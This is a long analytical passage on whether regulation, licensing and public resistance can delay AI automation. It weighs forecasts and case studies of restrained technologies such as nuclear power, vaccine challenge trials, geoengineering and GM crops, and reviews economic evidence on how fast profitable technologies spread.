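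Both experiments used AI that is now well out of date, and the verification tax should fall as errors get rarer or as software does more of the checking. Frey thinks it could also rise, because an AI agent that moves money or deletes a database by mistake does more damage than a chatbot that gets a paragraph wrong, and because firms that hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts will later have fewer experts who can check AI's work.

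He expects AI's potential to stay limited until regulations, compliance departments, professional norms, insurance and courts catch up. Liability law explains only part of this delay. A company would check an agent that handles its bank account even if nobody could sue, because the company would lose money if the agent made a mistake. Legal rules can also speed up adoption. A federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any text drafted by AI, which adds work but also tells them how they may use AI.

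### What the forecasts of delay imply

Only Cowen puts a number on future growth, and none of these writers names a date by which events could prove them wrong. Their arguments still imply rough predictions for the next ten years.

| Author | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Licensed, unionised and government jobs stay with people, and their services keep getting dearer | Health care or education gets steadily cheaper while the licensing laws stay in force |
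| Dourado | Little productivity growth in housing, energy, transport and health | Rapid productivity growth in those industries without political reform |
| Cowen | US growth of about 2.5% a year | Several years of growth at 4% or more |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Wide use of AI, with people still supervising it and most firms still reorganising | Most firms hand whole jobs to AI within a few years, without recursive self-improvement |
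| Frey, in Social Europe | Productivity growth below the 3% a year of the computer boom | Growth above 3% for several years, or professions that safely drop human checks |

The latest annual rise in US output per hour, 2.4%, is compatible with all five.

Delay caused by law is harder to separate from delay caused by reorganisation than these authors suggest. A new company built around AI has no old routines to change. If it can enter the market and undercut its rivals, their slowness no longer delays automation once customers switch. A licensing rule that keeps the newcomer out also protects the slow firms, so what looks like ordinary inertia in a hospital may last only because the law shields the hospital from competition. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly AI-run newcomers win customers in licensed and unlicensed trades.

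### The case that societies can refuse

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022 for people who feared that advanced AI might kill everyone but treated its arrival as inevitable. She argued that societies quite often hold back valuable technologies. One of her examples is a US rule that blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about half a million people a year worldwide.

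Grace also disputes the comparison with an arms race. In an arms race, each country does better by building the technology whatever its rival does, but that stops being true if the technology is likely to destroy whoever builds it. A government's choice would then depend on how dangerous it believes AI to be, as well as on how much wealth AI could bring.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint looks rarer than it is because histories of technology mostly cover what people built, which makes the technologies they gave up easy to overlook. This is a fair warning, but the missing cases are hard to interpret. People may have refused to build a technology, or it may not have been worth the money.

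Grace and Maas argue that restraint is possible, not that it will happen in the next ten years. The best evidence against them would be a serious attempt that failed, for example if the United States and China agreed to limit advanced AI and it spread anyway. If governments never try, that would show they are unwilling, but it would be weak evidence about whether they could succeed.

Jeffrey Heninger comes closer to a forecast in his "muddling along" essay for AI Impacts. He thinks AI could go the way of US nuclear power, without a world government to enforce a ban. Regulators tightened the rules on nuclear power until new plants were no longer profitable, and the rest of the economy kept growing. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of US electricity by 2000, but it supplied about 20%. Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States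 would build no new nuclear plants until 2023, and suggests the listener might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. He admits that the dates aren't quite fair, because they run from the start of construction at one plant to the end of construction at another.

Heninger doesn't expect a stifled industry to simply move abroad. Most innovation in any field happens in one or a few cities that are hard to reproduce, and countries that flout international rules seldom attract it. Copying a finished technology is much easier, so he concludes that governments can prevent an invention more easily than its spread. AI that writes software and drafts contracts already exists, and many countries could copy it, so his argument now applies mainly to AI that nobody has built yet, including any that could do nearly all paid work.

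Heninger also answers Erdil and Besiroglu, who expect a ban to fail as training gets cheaper. He argues that their estimates of how fast it gets cheaper come from a field with plenty of money and talent. Under a long pause, both would go to other industries, and he expects progress in training methods to slow dramatically. He adds that at several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, so few parties would have to cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree, arguing that the core techniques are well known, that rival states can match the leading systems within months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Both sides may be partly right, since a chip shortage hinders a country more in training the largest systems than in copying last year's.

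Shulman's argument assumes that officials would see how much a ban was costing them. Heninger's most useful point is that they only "know that someone is telling them this", and that promises about AI sound much like the hype around other technologies. Seeing a regulatory haven grow rich would persuade officials far more than a promise, but some country would have to become that haven first.

Heninger considers a halt plausible and says that effective bans take a concerted effort. Most of his examples are pauses of about 50 years, so he has little evidence about longer ones. According to Heninger, Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an ordinary build-up of regulation might pause AI research for 50 years, but not for 1,000. Barnett later co-wrote the Mechanize essay that calls full automation inevitable. The two positions are compatible, because regulation could delay full automation by 50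 years without preventing it.

If Heninger's scenario happened in the next ten years, the leading AI countries would tighten their rules until the largest training runs were no longer profitable. The current boom in data centres shows that this hasn't happened yet, though nuclear power also boomed before it stalled. His view would be less plausible if strict rules in the United States sent AI research to a permissive country and the research did just as well there.

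### Choosing whether AI replaces or assists workers

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and his fellow laureate Simon Johnson argue for a partial refusal of automation. They say that societies can steer technology toward replacing workers or toward making them more useful, and that the outcome depends on who holds power. British workers gained little from the first decades of industrialisation but did better later, when they had unions, more of them could vote and new industries were creating new kinds of work. For AI, Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to stop taxing labour more heavily than equipment, fund tools that assist workers and give employees more say.

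Without such changes, they expect employers to keep installing what they call so-so automation, which removes jobs without doing the work much better, with self-checkout tills as the usual example. Their view would be less plausible if AI automation raised wages broadly without any of these policies, or if countries that adopted the policies replaced workers just as fast as countries that didn't.

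A general-purpose technology is hard to steer at the design stage. A model that helps a notary draft deeds can also draft them without the notary, so once the model exists, it is mostly employers and lawmakers who choose whether it assists workers or replaces them. Choosing assistance also seems to forgo few economic gains if AI is worth as little as Acemoglu still estimates, so he has had no reason to change his mind about it.

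### Barriers that large gains have never tested

The best short reply to both groups comes from a commenter on Dourado's essay in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Heretical thoughts on AI*. The commenter wrote that excessive regulation and local opposition to building hold back an economy growing at 2% or 3%, but probably wouldn't matter much at 20% or 30%. The barriers that Andreessen and Dourado list have withstood technologies that might have raised national income by a few per cent. No sector's rules have faced a technology that could multiply incomes many times over, so their survival so far is little evidence that they would withstand one.

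This reply works better against laws than against the other causes of delay. A legislature that wanted the money could repeal a licensing rule in weeks, but it couldn't shorten the time needed to find out whether a drug harms people after two years of use. The reply also depends on growth reaching 20% somewhere, which couldn't happen until AI had got past the barriers in several large industries. Like Shulman, the commenter expects a few countries to lead.

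Migration offers a partial test of whether very large gains overcome political resistance. In 2011 the economist Michael Clemens reviewed estimates of what the world would gain if people could move freely between countries, and most were between 50% and 150% of world output. No rich country has opened its borders to everyone. Most of the gain would go to the migrants, who can't vote in the countries that would have to admit them. Voters who expected to lose their wages to AI automation would have just as little reason to care about the total gain. But a gain of 150% is small next to the hundredfold rise Shulman has in mind, which would give a government far more money to compensate those voters.

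## Whether the technologies that regulation held back were worth little

The argument that AI is too valuable to refuse relies on the assumption that the technologies refused in the past were worth little. If governments have already passed up technologies worth trillions of dollars, people who expect resistance to succeed have better precedents than nuclear power.

How much is lost by refusing a technology seems larger or smaller depending on whose benefit counts. A technology's social value is its benefit to everybody, and its captured value is the part that goes to those who decide whether to use it. The captured value can be tiny even when the social value is huge.

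### The AI Impacts case studies

In 2023 AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's "muddling along" essay, tried to estimate how much money people had forgone by resisting certain technologies. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, staff looked for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. They found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading related work, then picked the promising ones. Heninger wrote up three: nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere) and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease.

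This method can show that restraint of valuable technologies happens, but not how often, because it covers only cases where restraint worked. The definition also excludes resistance by people protecting their own jobs from a machine, the kind AI automation seems most likely to provoke.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the value forgone in ranges that span a factor of ten:

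- Nuclear power, in some countries: $1 billion to $10 billion a year, plus 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Geoengineering: $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.
- Challenge trials for Covid vaccines: $1 trillion to $10 trillion in total.

World output was about $100 trillion a year at the time. The nuclear figure is therefore 0.001% to 0.01% of world output, and the geoengineering figure is 1% to 10%, or half that if the world economy doubles by mid-century. The figure for challenge trials is a one-time loss of 1% to 10% of a year's output.

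### Nuclear power

In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates what the US lost by restricting nuclear power, supposing that reactors had replaced coal for a fifth of its electricity. The country generates about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, and he thinks that under better rules nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. Lower carbon emissions would add about $30 billion, for a total of 0.2% of US GDP. If reactors had replaced natural gas instead, the $16 billion saving would almost disappear.

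Those sums leave out deaths from air pollution, and Heninger estimates that replacing the coal would prevent about 20,000 of them a year. At $10 million a life, close to the value US agencies use, that adds $200 billion a year and raises the total loss to around 1% of GDP. A power company deciding what to build would have captured almost none of this benefit, because it doesn't pay for the harm its pollution does to people's health.

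The benefit of cheap electricity is limited, too. Americans spend about $400 billion a year on electricity, so even free power would have saved them less than 2% of GDP, though it might also have made new industries possible. France, which gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors, is no richer than Germany, which has closed all its reactors. The two countries differ in many other ways, but if nuclear power could double incomes, France would be richer than Germany.

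Germany's nuclear phase-out has the best cost estimates. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or 0.1% to 0.2% of German GDP. Most of it comes from deaths caused by burning fossil fuels. Their 2019 working paper put the cost higher, at $12 billion, and found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. Apart from the air pollution, both were close substitutes for the reactors.

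Italy gave up nuclear power for longer. After the Chernobyl disaster, voters rejected it in a 1987 referendum, and the country had shut its four reactors by 1990. A later government that wanted to build new ones said the decision had cost over €50 billion, which Heninger converts to €1.8 billion a year, or about 0.1% of GDP. In 2011, just after the Fukushima accident, 94% of voters rejected that government's plan. Italy began to loosen its ban in September 2026, when the Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that lets the government draft licensing and safety rules but authorises no reactors (Zampano 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*). The government cited energy security, climate targets and rising demand, including from data centres. Italy had managed without reactors partly by importing electricity from its neighbours' nuclear plants.

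### Whether regulation made nuclear power less valuable

All these estimates value the technology roughly as it is now, but regulation may be one reason it isn't worth more. Most technologies get cheaper as people make more of them, often by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Rick Korzekwa, who summarised the project in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, thinks reactors followed this pattern until about 1970. Then stricter rules and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and made it harder to run small experiments with new designs. Engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply, so costs stayed high and utilities ordered even fewer plants.

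In an appendix, Heninger takes $150 per megawatt-hour as the current cost of new US nuclear power, of which construction is 80%, or $120. South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the US price. At Korean prices, construction would cost $30 and the total would be $60, cheaper than most coal and about the same as gas.

AI Impacts blames safety oversight for most of the difference. Reactors that US companies started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much, and the regulator often changed its requirements during construction. Other countries' experience gives this some support. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, find that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China, they had halved by the early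 2000s and have stayed fairly stable since, which the paper credits to stable regulation, cheap state finance and a deliberate effort to make components domestically. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, also argues that the American increase was a policy choice, since several other countries avoided it.

Engineers who have broken down the costs of nuclear plants attribute less of the increase to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines 107 US plants and finds that each doubling of total capacity multiplied the cost of a plant by about 2.15. In three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest. The paper also breaks down the rise in the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor, from 1976 to 2017. About 30% of the rise came from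 safety staff and inspectors slowing the work on site, and another 30% or so came from redesign, some of it for safety. Most of the rest came from falling productivity. Interviews with building workers suggest that they were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashes between crews.

If that 30% applied to the whole tenfold increase, which Eash-Gates and colleagues don't claim, US costs would still have risen about sevenfold without the inspectors. But 30% is probably too low for regulation as a whole. For example, a crew may be idle because engineers are redrawing a pipe to meet a rule that changed the month before, and nobody can say exactly how much of that delay came from the rule and how much from management.

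Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, attribute a still smaller share to the regulator. In their model, the regulator causes 22% of the cost gap between a well-run US plant of 1987 and a typical one, and the design and management team causes 41%. But both plants had the same regulator, so the comparison doesn't measure costs that the rules imposed on every plant.

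Another explanation for the rising costs is the choice of large reactors, which are huge projects that don't scale easily and are hard to get better at building. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) reports that costs rose with experience in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, West Germany and India, but not in South Korea. The Cato Institute says some of the American rules were responses to real accidents, such as a 1975 fire that burned through cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

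Regulation probably caused much, but not all, of the rise in the cost of American nuclear power, so nuclear power is worth less today than it would have been under steadier rules. Its potential benefits were still limited, since even a perfect reactor programme could hardly have saved Americans more than they spend on electricity. Regulation could do more damage in the same way to a technology with larger potential benefits. If hospitals couldn't let AI treat patients, developers would have less chance to find and correct its mistakes, and the AI would remain less useful.

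### Vaccine challenge trials

An ordinary vaccine trial gives thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo, then waits for enough of them to fall ill. A challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, needs only a few dozen people and takes about two months. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, so they are not generally prohibited. For Covid, 38,000 people from 166 countries offered to take part, but the first challenge trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

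In AI Impacts' study, Heninger calculates the savings from faster vaccines by starting with an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion, including deaths, and spreading it evenly over 25 months. Challenge trials that brought the vaccines forward by two months would have saved the country $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion. He multiplies this by four to get a figure for the whole world, because the United States produces about a quarter of world output. He also considers a version that saves six months by exposing volunteers directly to people already ill, which he calls very speculative.

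The calculation assumes that getting vaccines two months earlier would have shortened the pandemic by two months, but vaccines didn't end the pandemic. About 540,000 Americans died of Covid in its first year and 430,000 in its second, when most adults could get vaccinated. Based on that difference, vaccines two months earlier would have saved about 20,000 American lives, while Heninger's main method implies 90,000 to 110,000. He thinks both estimates are too low, partly because people became less careful once they had vaccines. If the money saved fell in the same proportion as the lives, the worldwide gain would be about $1 trillion, at the bottom of the range.

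The two-month saving is doubtful. Before a challenge trial, researchers have to produce a pure supply of the virus and find a dose that causes only mild illness. Heninger says these preparations usually take at least 12 to 18 months but could take as few as eight. Scientists sequenced the virus in January 2020, so eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November, the month Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. To save two months, researchers would have had to finish preparing by July. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a more favourable estimate, from a study in which challenge trials would have saved between one and eight months, and between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life.

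Hardly any of this value would have gone to the people who decided. Heninger estimates that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars in extra profit by selling its vaccine two months earlier, about a thousandth of the social value he estimates. The review boards that must approve medical research would have gained nothing. Congress created these boards in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated. A board gets little credit for approving a successful trial, but a lot of blame for approving one that the public comes to see as unethical. Researchers can't appeal a board's decision.

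The US government, by contrast, had an enormous stake. The pandemic was costing the country hundreds of billions of dollars a month, an election was due in November, and officials had already ordered hundreds of millions of doses of vaccines that might not work. The government still left the decision to boards and regulators who were insulated from those pressures. Congress had arranged for the decision to be made by people who would capture little of the value. Legislatures do something similar whenever they let a professional board decide who may do a job.

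### Geoengineering

Planes could spray enough particles to offset global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year. AI Impacts estimates that side effects, such as weaker solar power and possibly poorer harvests, could cost as much as another $100 billion a year, while the avoided damage would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion. One large country could pay for the whole programme, but Heninger estimates that it would gain only about $10 billion a year on balance, which makes it less surprising that none has tried.

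That $10 billion may understate what a large country would gain. Heninger bases the figure on what governments now spend on climate policy and what they expect to gain from it. A country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would avoid $100 billion to $1 trillion in damage a year by mid-century. But most of that benefit would arrive decades from now, and people would blame the politicians who approved the spraying for the next failed monsoon, whether or not the spraying caused it.

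Scientists did more than governments to hold geoengineering back. Until 2006, a taboo kept them to one or two papers a year on it. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Between 2010 and AI Impacts' study in 2023, researchers twice tried to run outdoor experiments, but neither took place because most climate scientists opposed them and environmental groups campaigned against them. Governments are unwilling to deploy geoengineering without knowing its risks, and they can't learn the risks without experiments. This may be starting to change, since a British government research agency agreed in 2025 to fund several small outdoor trials.

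Some people dispute that solar geoengineering is worth trillions. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far had only marginal effects on human societies. If the damage stays small, society loses little by holding geoengineering back. A war or a change of government could also interrupt the spraying and let decades of warming arrive at once.

### Crops, aircraft, cloning and petrol

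Genetically modified crops bring large gains to the farmers who grow them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies and found that the crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, with larger gains in poor countries. The European Union has approved very few of them for cultivation. *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income* (Park and colleagues, 2011) estimated that this restriction cost European farmers €443 million to €929 million a year, less than 0.01% of the EU's GDP. The loss is small relative to GDP because farming is a small part of a rich economy, conventional seed is a close substitute, and Europe imports modified soya to feed its animals.

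As with reactors, the restrictions also discouraged development. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States and stopped developing modified crops for the European market.

The harm can be greater elsewhere. Golden Rice is genetically modified to supply vitamin A, which many poor children lack. The children who would have benefited had no say in the decision to delay it. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over ten years of delay.

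In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise from sonic booms. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, could then serve American cities only from across the sea. It also burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and Pan Am and TWA had given up their options to buy it two months before the final rule was issued. The value lost to the ban was probably modest. If 10 million passengers a year each saved two and a half hours that they valued at $100 an hour, the gain would be $2.5 billion a year, about 0.01% of US GDP, before subtracting the cost of fuel.

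The rule limited speed rather than noise, so manufacturers had little reason to develop a quieter supersonic aircraft. Dourado and Samuel Hammond criticized the rule for this in *Make America Boom Again* (2016) and proposed a noise limit instead. In June 2025, 52 years after the ban took effect, President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it and set a noise standard in its place.

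Human cloning has been possible in principle since 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Dozens of countries ban it, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Nobody has a credible estimate of what cloning would be worth. Ordinary conception and fertility treatment are close substitutes for couples who want children. Any advantage to a country would be decades away, as the Mechanize essay points out, and clones of great scientists might choose other careers or move abroad. The procedure is also unsafe. When Chinese researchers cloned macaques in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. The bans on cloning are therefore weak evidence about whether countries would refuse a technology that quickly made them rich.

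New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol is the smallest case but the closest to AI automation, since it reserves for people a job that a machine has made unnecessary. The state passed the ban in 1949 and is now the only one with such a law. *The Jersey Pump Principle* (Dressel, 2026) attributes it to independent station owners and labour advocates who wanted to protect jobs. Drivers there buy roughly 4 billion gallons a year. If attendants add 5 to 15 cents a gallon, the ban costs $200 million to $600 million a year, or around 0.05% of the state's output. Many residents don't regard this as a loss. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, nearly three-quarters said they preferred to have someone pump their petrol for them.

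A law that costs drivers this little can last for generations because no driver loses enough to campaign against it. US government statisticians distinguish more than 800 occupations, and if each had a rule that cost 0.05% of output, the rules together would cost about 40% of output.

### Social value and captured value compared

| Technology held back | Value forgone | Close substitute | Who would have captured the value | Governments that had to hold back | How long, and whether it still holds |
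|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 0.1–0.2% of GDP a year; about 1% in the US counting deaths | Coal, gas, imported electricity | Utilities and their customers, but not most of the health benefit | One for each ban | Italy since 1987, now easing; Germany's phase-out dates from 2011 and holds; almost no new US plants since the late 1970s |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, disputed | Cutting emissions, at much higher cost | Mostly future voters, in many countries | Every country able to pay for it | Since the 1970s; holds |
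| Covid challenge trials | $1–10 trillion once, possibly far less | Ordinary trials | The public; drug firms a little; review boards nothing | Every country developing a vaccine | Until after the first vaccines |
| GM crops in the EU | €0.4–0.9 billion a year | Conventional seed, imported feed | Farmers and seed companies | The EU and its members | Since the late 1990s; mostly holds |
| Supersonic flight over the US | Perhaps $2.5 billion a year | Ordinary jets | Airlines and passengers | One | 52 years, until the 2025 repeal order |
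| Human cloning | Unknown | Conception, fertility treatment | Hardly anyone for 20 years | Every country with the skills | Since 1997; holds |
| Self-service petrol in New Jersey | $0.2–0.6 billion a year | Attendants | Drivers and station owners | One state | Since 1949; holds |

The claim that governments refuse only technologies that are worth little fits nuclear power, the crops, the aircraft and the petrol pumps. Each had a close substitute, and only nuclear power's value comes near 1% of GDP, and only if deaths are counted. The claim doesn't fit geoengineering if its benefits are anything like AI Impacts' estimate, and it fits challenge trials only if the lowest estimates of their value are right.

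Supporters of the claim can rescue it by counting only captured value. Korzekwa comes close to this when he calls the uncertainty over who would have gained the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. The amendment is reasonable, but it changes what the claim predicts about AI. A firm that replaces its accountants with software keeps the savings, so it will push hard to be allowed to. Korzekwa expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of reactors or geoengineering. A medical board, however, gains nothing from cheaper diagnosis and gets the blame for a fatal error, much like the boards that review challenge trials. If captured value is what matters, resistance could last in licensed occupations however much society would gain from automating them.

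Preventing geoengineering and cloning required restraint from every capable country, and they all held back without a binding worldwide treaty. A defector therefore doesn't always appear, even when many governments could defect. But defecting in either case would have gained a country little in the next few years, whereas the regulatory haven Shulman describes would start getting rich almost at once.

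The gains forgone in the seven refusals were all far smaller than those Shulman has in mind. The highest estimate, for geoengineering, is a tenth of today's world output, and a tenfold rise in income would be worth 90 times as much. The cases show that governments sometimes forgo more than small gains, but neither they nor the barriers that Andreessen and Dourado list show whether governments would forgo gains as large as Shulman's.

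### Opposition that people have forgotten

All seven cases are on the list because resistance worked, at least for a while. When opponents lose, people usually forget that anybody opposed the technology. The Harvard innovation scholar Calestous Juma collected many such stories in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). Charles II of England ordered coffeehouses to close in 1675 and backed down within days. Companies that cut and shipped natural ice campaigned against mechanical refrigeration, which hardly anyone would now name as a controversial technology. The American musicians' union stopped its members from making records for about two years from 1942, because recorded music was taking work away from them.

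Juma argues that people resist the losses they expect from a new technology more than its novelty, and that opposition grows when the benefits seem likely to go to a few while the risks fall on many. He doesn't find that valuable technologies always overcome resistance quickly. But his examples are skewed the opposite way from AI Impacts', since most of the technologies he describes were eventually adopted.

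Margarine is the most instructive example because, by the rule in the Mechanize essay, a cheap product with an obvious close substitute should have been easy to suppress for good. Dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax it in 1886, and some states required sellers to dye it pink to make it unappetizing. Congress repealed the federal tax in 1950. Low value may make a technology easier to hold back, but it doesn't guarantee that the restraint will last.

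Hindsight also distorts judgments of how much these technologies were worth. Refrigeration looks very valuable after more than a century of improvement, while nuclear power and genetically modified crops look modest partly because restrictions kept them from improving as much. An observer in 1880 might have thought mechanical cooling a minor convenience for brewers. A fairer test would take many technologies, including ones nobody fought over, and check whether those expected to bring their users more profit spread faster.

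## Whether more profitable technologies spread faster

Economists have run versions of this test since the 1950s and have mostly found that people adopt a technology faster where it earns them more. But they studied much smaller gains than AI automation might bring, and mostly studied people who could adopt the technology without permission.

### The adoption curve

A graph of the share of people or firms that use a new technology usually looks like a stretched S. Few use it at first, then many switch within a short time, and the last ones follow slowly. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

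P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling where that share levels off, b is the speed of adoption, and a sets the date when adoption takes off. Growth depends on how many have already switched and how many have yet to, so it is fastest halfway to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, adoption takes four years to go from 12% to 88% when b is 1, and eight years when b is 0.5.

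One explanation for the S-shaped adoption curve is that people learn from earlier users, so each new user makes the next more likely. Another is that users differ, and the technology becomes profitable for large firms before small ones. The shape alone can't show which explanation is right because, as Metcalfe warns in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, very different processes can produce similar curves. A union that delayed the first few installations might produce much the same curve as slow learning.

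### Hybrid corn

The classic evidence on whether more profitable technologies spread faster comes from hybrid corn, which yields about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn. Iowa farmers planted it on 6% of their corn land in 1935 and on 90% in 1940, while parts of Alabama still hadn't reached 10% by 1948.

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted adoption curves to 31 states and 132 smaller districts to find out why some switched so much faster than others. He used two measures of how much a farmer stood to gain. One was the yield per acre before hybrids arrived, since 20% more of a large harvest is worth more than 20% more of a small one. The other was how much land the average farm had in corn. For the states, he estimated:

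log b′ = constant + 0.66 log(earlier yield) + 0.30 log(corn acres per farm)

Here b′ is the speed of adoption, adjusted for differences in the ceiling. States with twice the yield switched about 58% faster, and those with twice as much corn per farm about 23% faster. Together, the two measures explain 67% of the variation between states, or 57% to 69% in other versions of the calculation.

Profit also affected how far adoption went. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that nearly all the corn in most of the Midwest was hybrid by 1959. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, adoption levelled off at 30% to 60% because the seed wasn't profitable on poor land.

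Griliches couldn't measure profit well. Three sets of official figures on how much more the hybrids yielded disagreed, which is partly why he used the earlier yields as a stand-in. He had no data on advertising by seed companies or on the work of government farm advisers. Farmers on good land also tended to be more prosperous, so some of the apparent effect of profit may be an effect of wealth or education, although adding an index of living standards made no significant difference. Year-to-year changes in profit hardly mattered. In Kansas they explained only 1% to 4% of the variation, while a simple time trend explained about 90%.

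Once good hybrid seed was on sale, farmers could plant it without a licence, and it didn't threaten farmworkers' jobs. Resistance came earlier and affected when seed companies entered each region. They generally went first to the places with the most corn, and the correlation between the size of the local market and the date of entry was about 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast. Hybrids reached the Southeast late, partly because its public research stations bred few good ones before the mid-1940s and partly because of what Griliches called "obstacles put in the way of private seed companies". His earlier study mentions that some areas used the state's police powers to keep outside seed firms from competing with local ones. He doesn't estimate how many years this delayed hybrids, but even his evidence for the influence of profit includes some successful resistance.

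### Twelve industrial innovations

Seed is cheap, and a farmer can try it in one field. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) studied twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways, most of which required expensive equipment. In Mansfield's model, a firm is more likely to adopt an innovation if it is highly profitable and if many other firms already use it, and less likely if it costs a lot relative to the firm's assets.

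Mansfield (1965), in *Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, restates the result in terms of g, the number of years it takes for adoption to rise from 10% to 90% of major firms:

1/g = c + 0.121p − a small amount that depends on the cost of the investment

The measure of profit, p, is the payback time firms normally demanded divided by the innovation's payback time. If p is 2, the innovation pays for itself in half the time firms demanded. The constant c differs by industry: −0.066 for brewing, −0.118 for steel, −0.130 for coal and −0.134 for railways. On the railways, raising p from 1.5 to 2 cuts the time an innovation takes to spread from more than 20 years to less than ten.

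The equation fits the data with a correlation of 0.997. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the equation estimates six numbers, four of them industry constants, from only twelve innovations. Metcalfe also points out that technologies tend to improve as they spread, so profit may be partly a result of adoption.

Resistance may partly explain the differences between the industry constants. For equally profitable and equally expensive innovations, with p at 1.5, adoption took about 9 years in brewing and about 22 on the railways. That gap is too large to be chance, though the smaller gaps between railways, coal and steel could be. Mansfield suggests that conservative managers, weak finances and the attitude of railway workers may have contributed, but the equation can't separate their effects.

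All twelve innovations in the study eventually spread. If a union or a regulator had stopped a profitable machine altogether, the machine wouldn't be in the data, so the study can't show how often that happened.

### Valuable technologies that took decades

Comparisons between countries suggest that even valuable technologies can spread slowly. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given country, known as the adoption lag, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 47 years.

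In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. They found that newer technologies arrived much sooner. The average lag was 117 years for mechanical spindles, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. The lags fell partly because of when the data end. 4G was introduced in 2009 and its data stop in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years. Some fairly recent inventions also had long lags, including solar cells, at 56 years.

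A technology can also reach a country and still be far from mass deployment. Fink and colleagues find that developing countries use the average technology only about half as intensively as rich ones. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the S-shaped curve no longer fitted when they measured how heavily people used each technology as well as how many used it.

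These studies don't measure profit, so they can't show whether it speeds adoption. But electricity was surely among the most valuable technologies on the list, and it still took half a century to reach the average country. The studies also don't separate the delay caused by reorganisation from the delay caused by resistance. In a 2006 version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn attribute the lags largely to low education and a lack of openness to trade. Poor schooling isn't resistance, but a trade barrier can be if it is meant to protect local producers. Comin and Hobijn examined the role of lobbies in a separate study.

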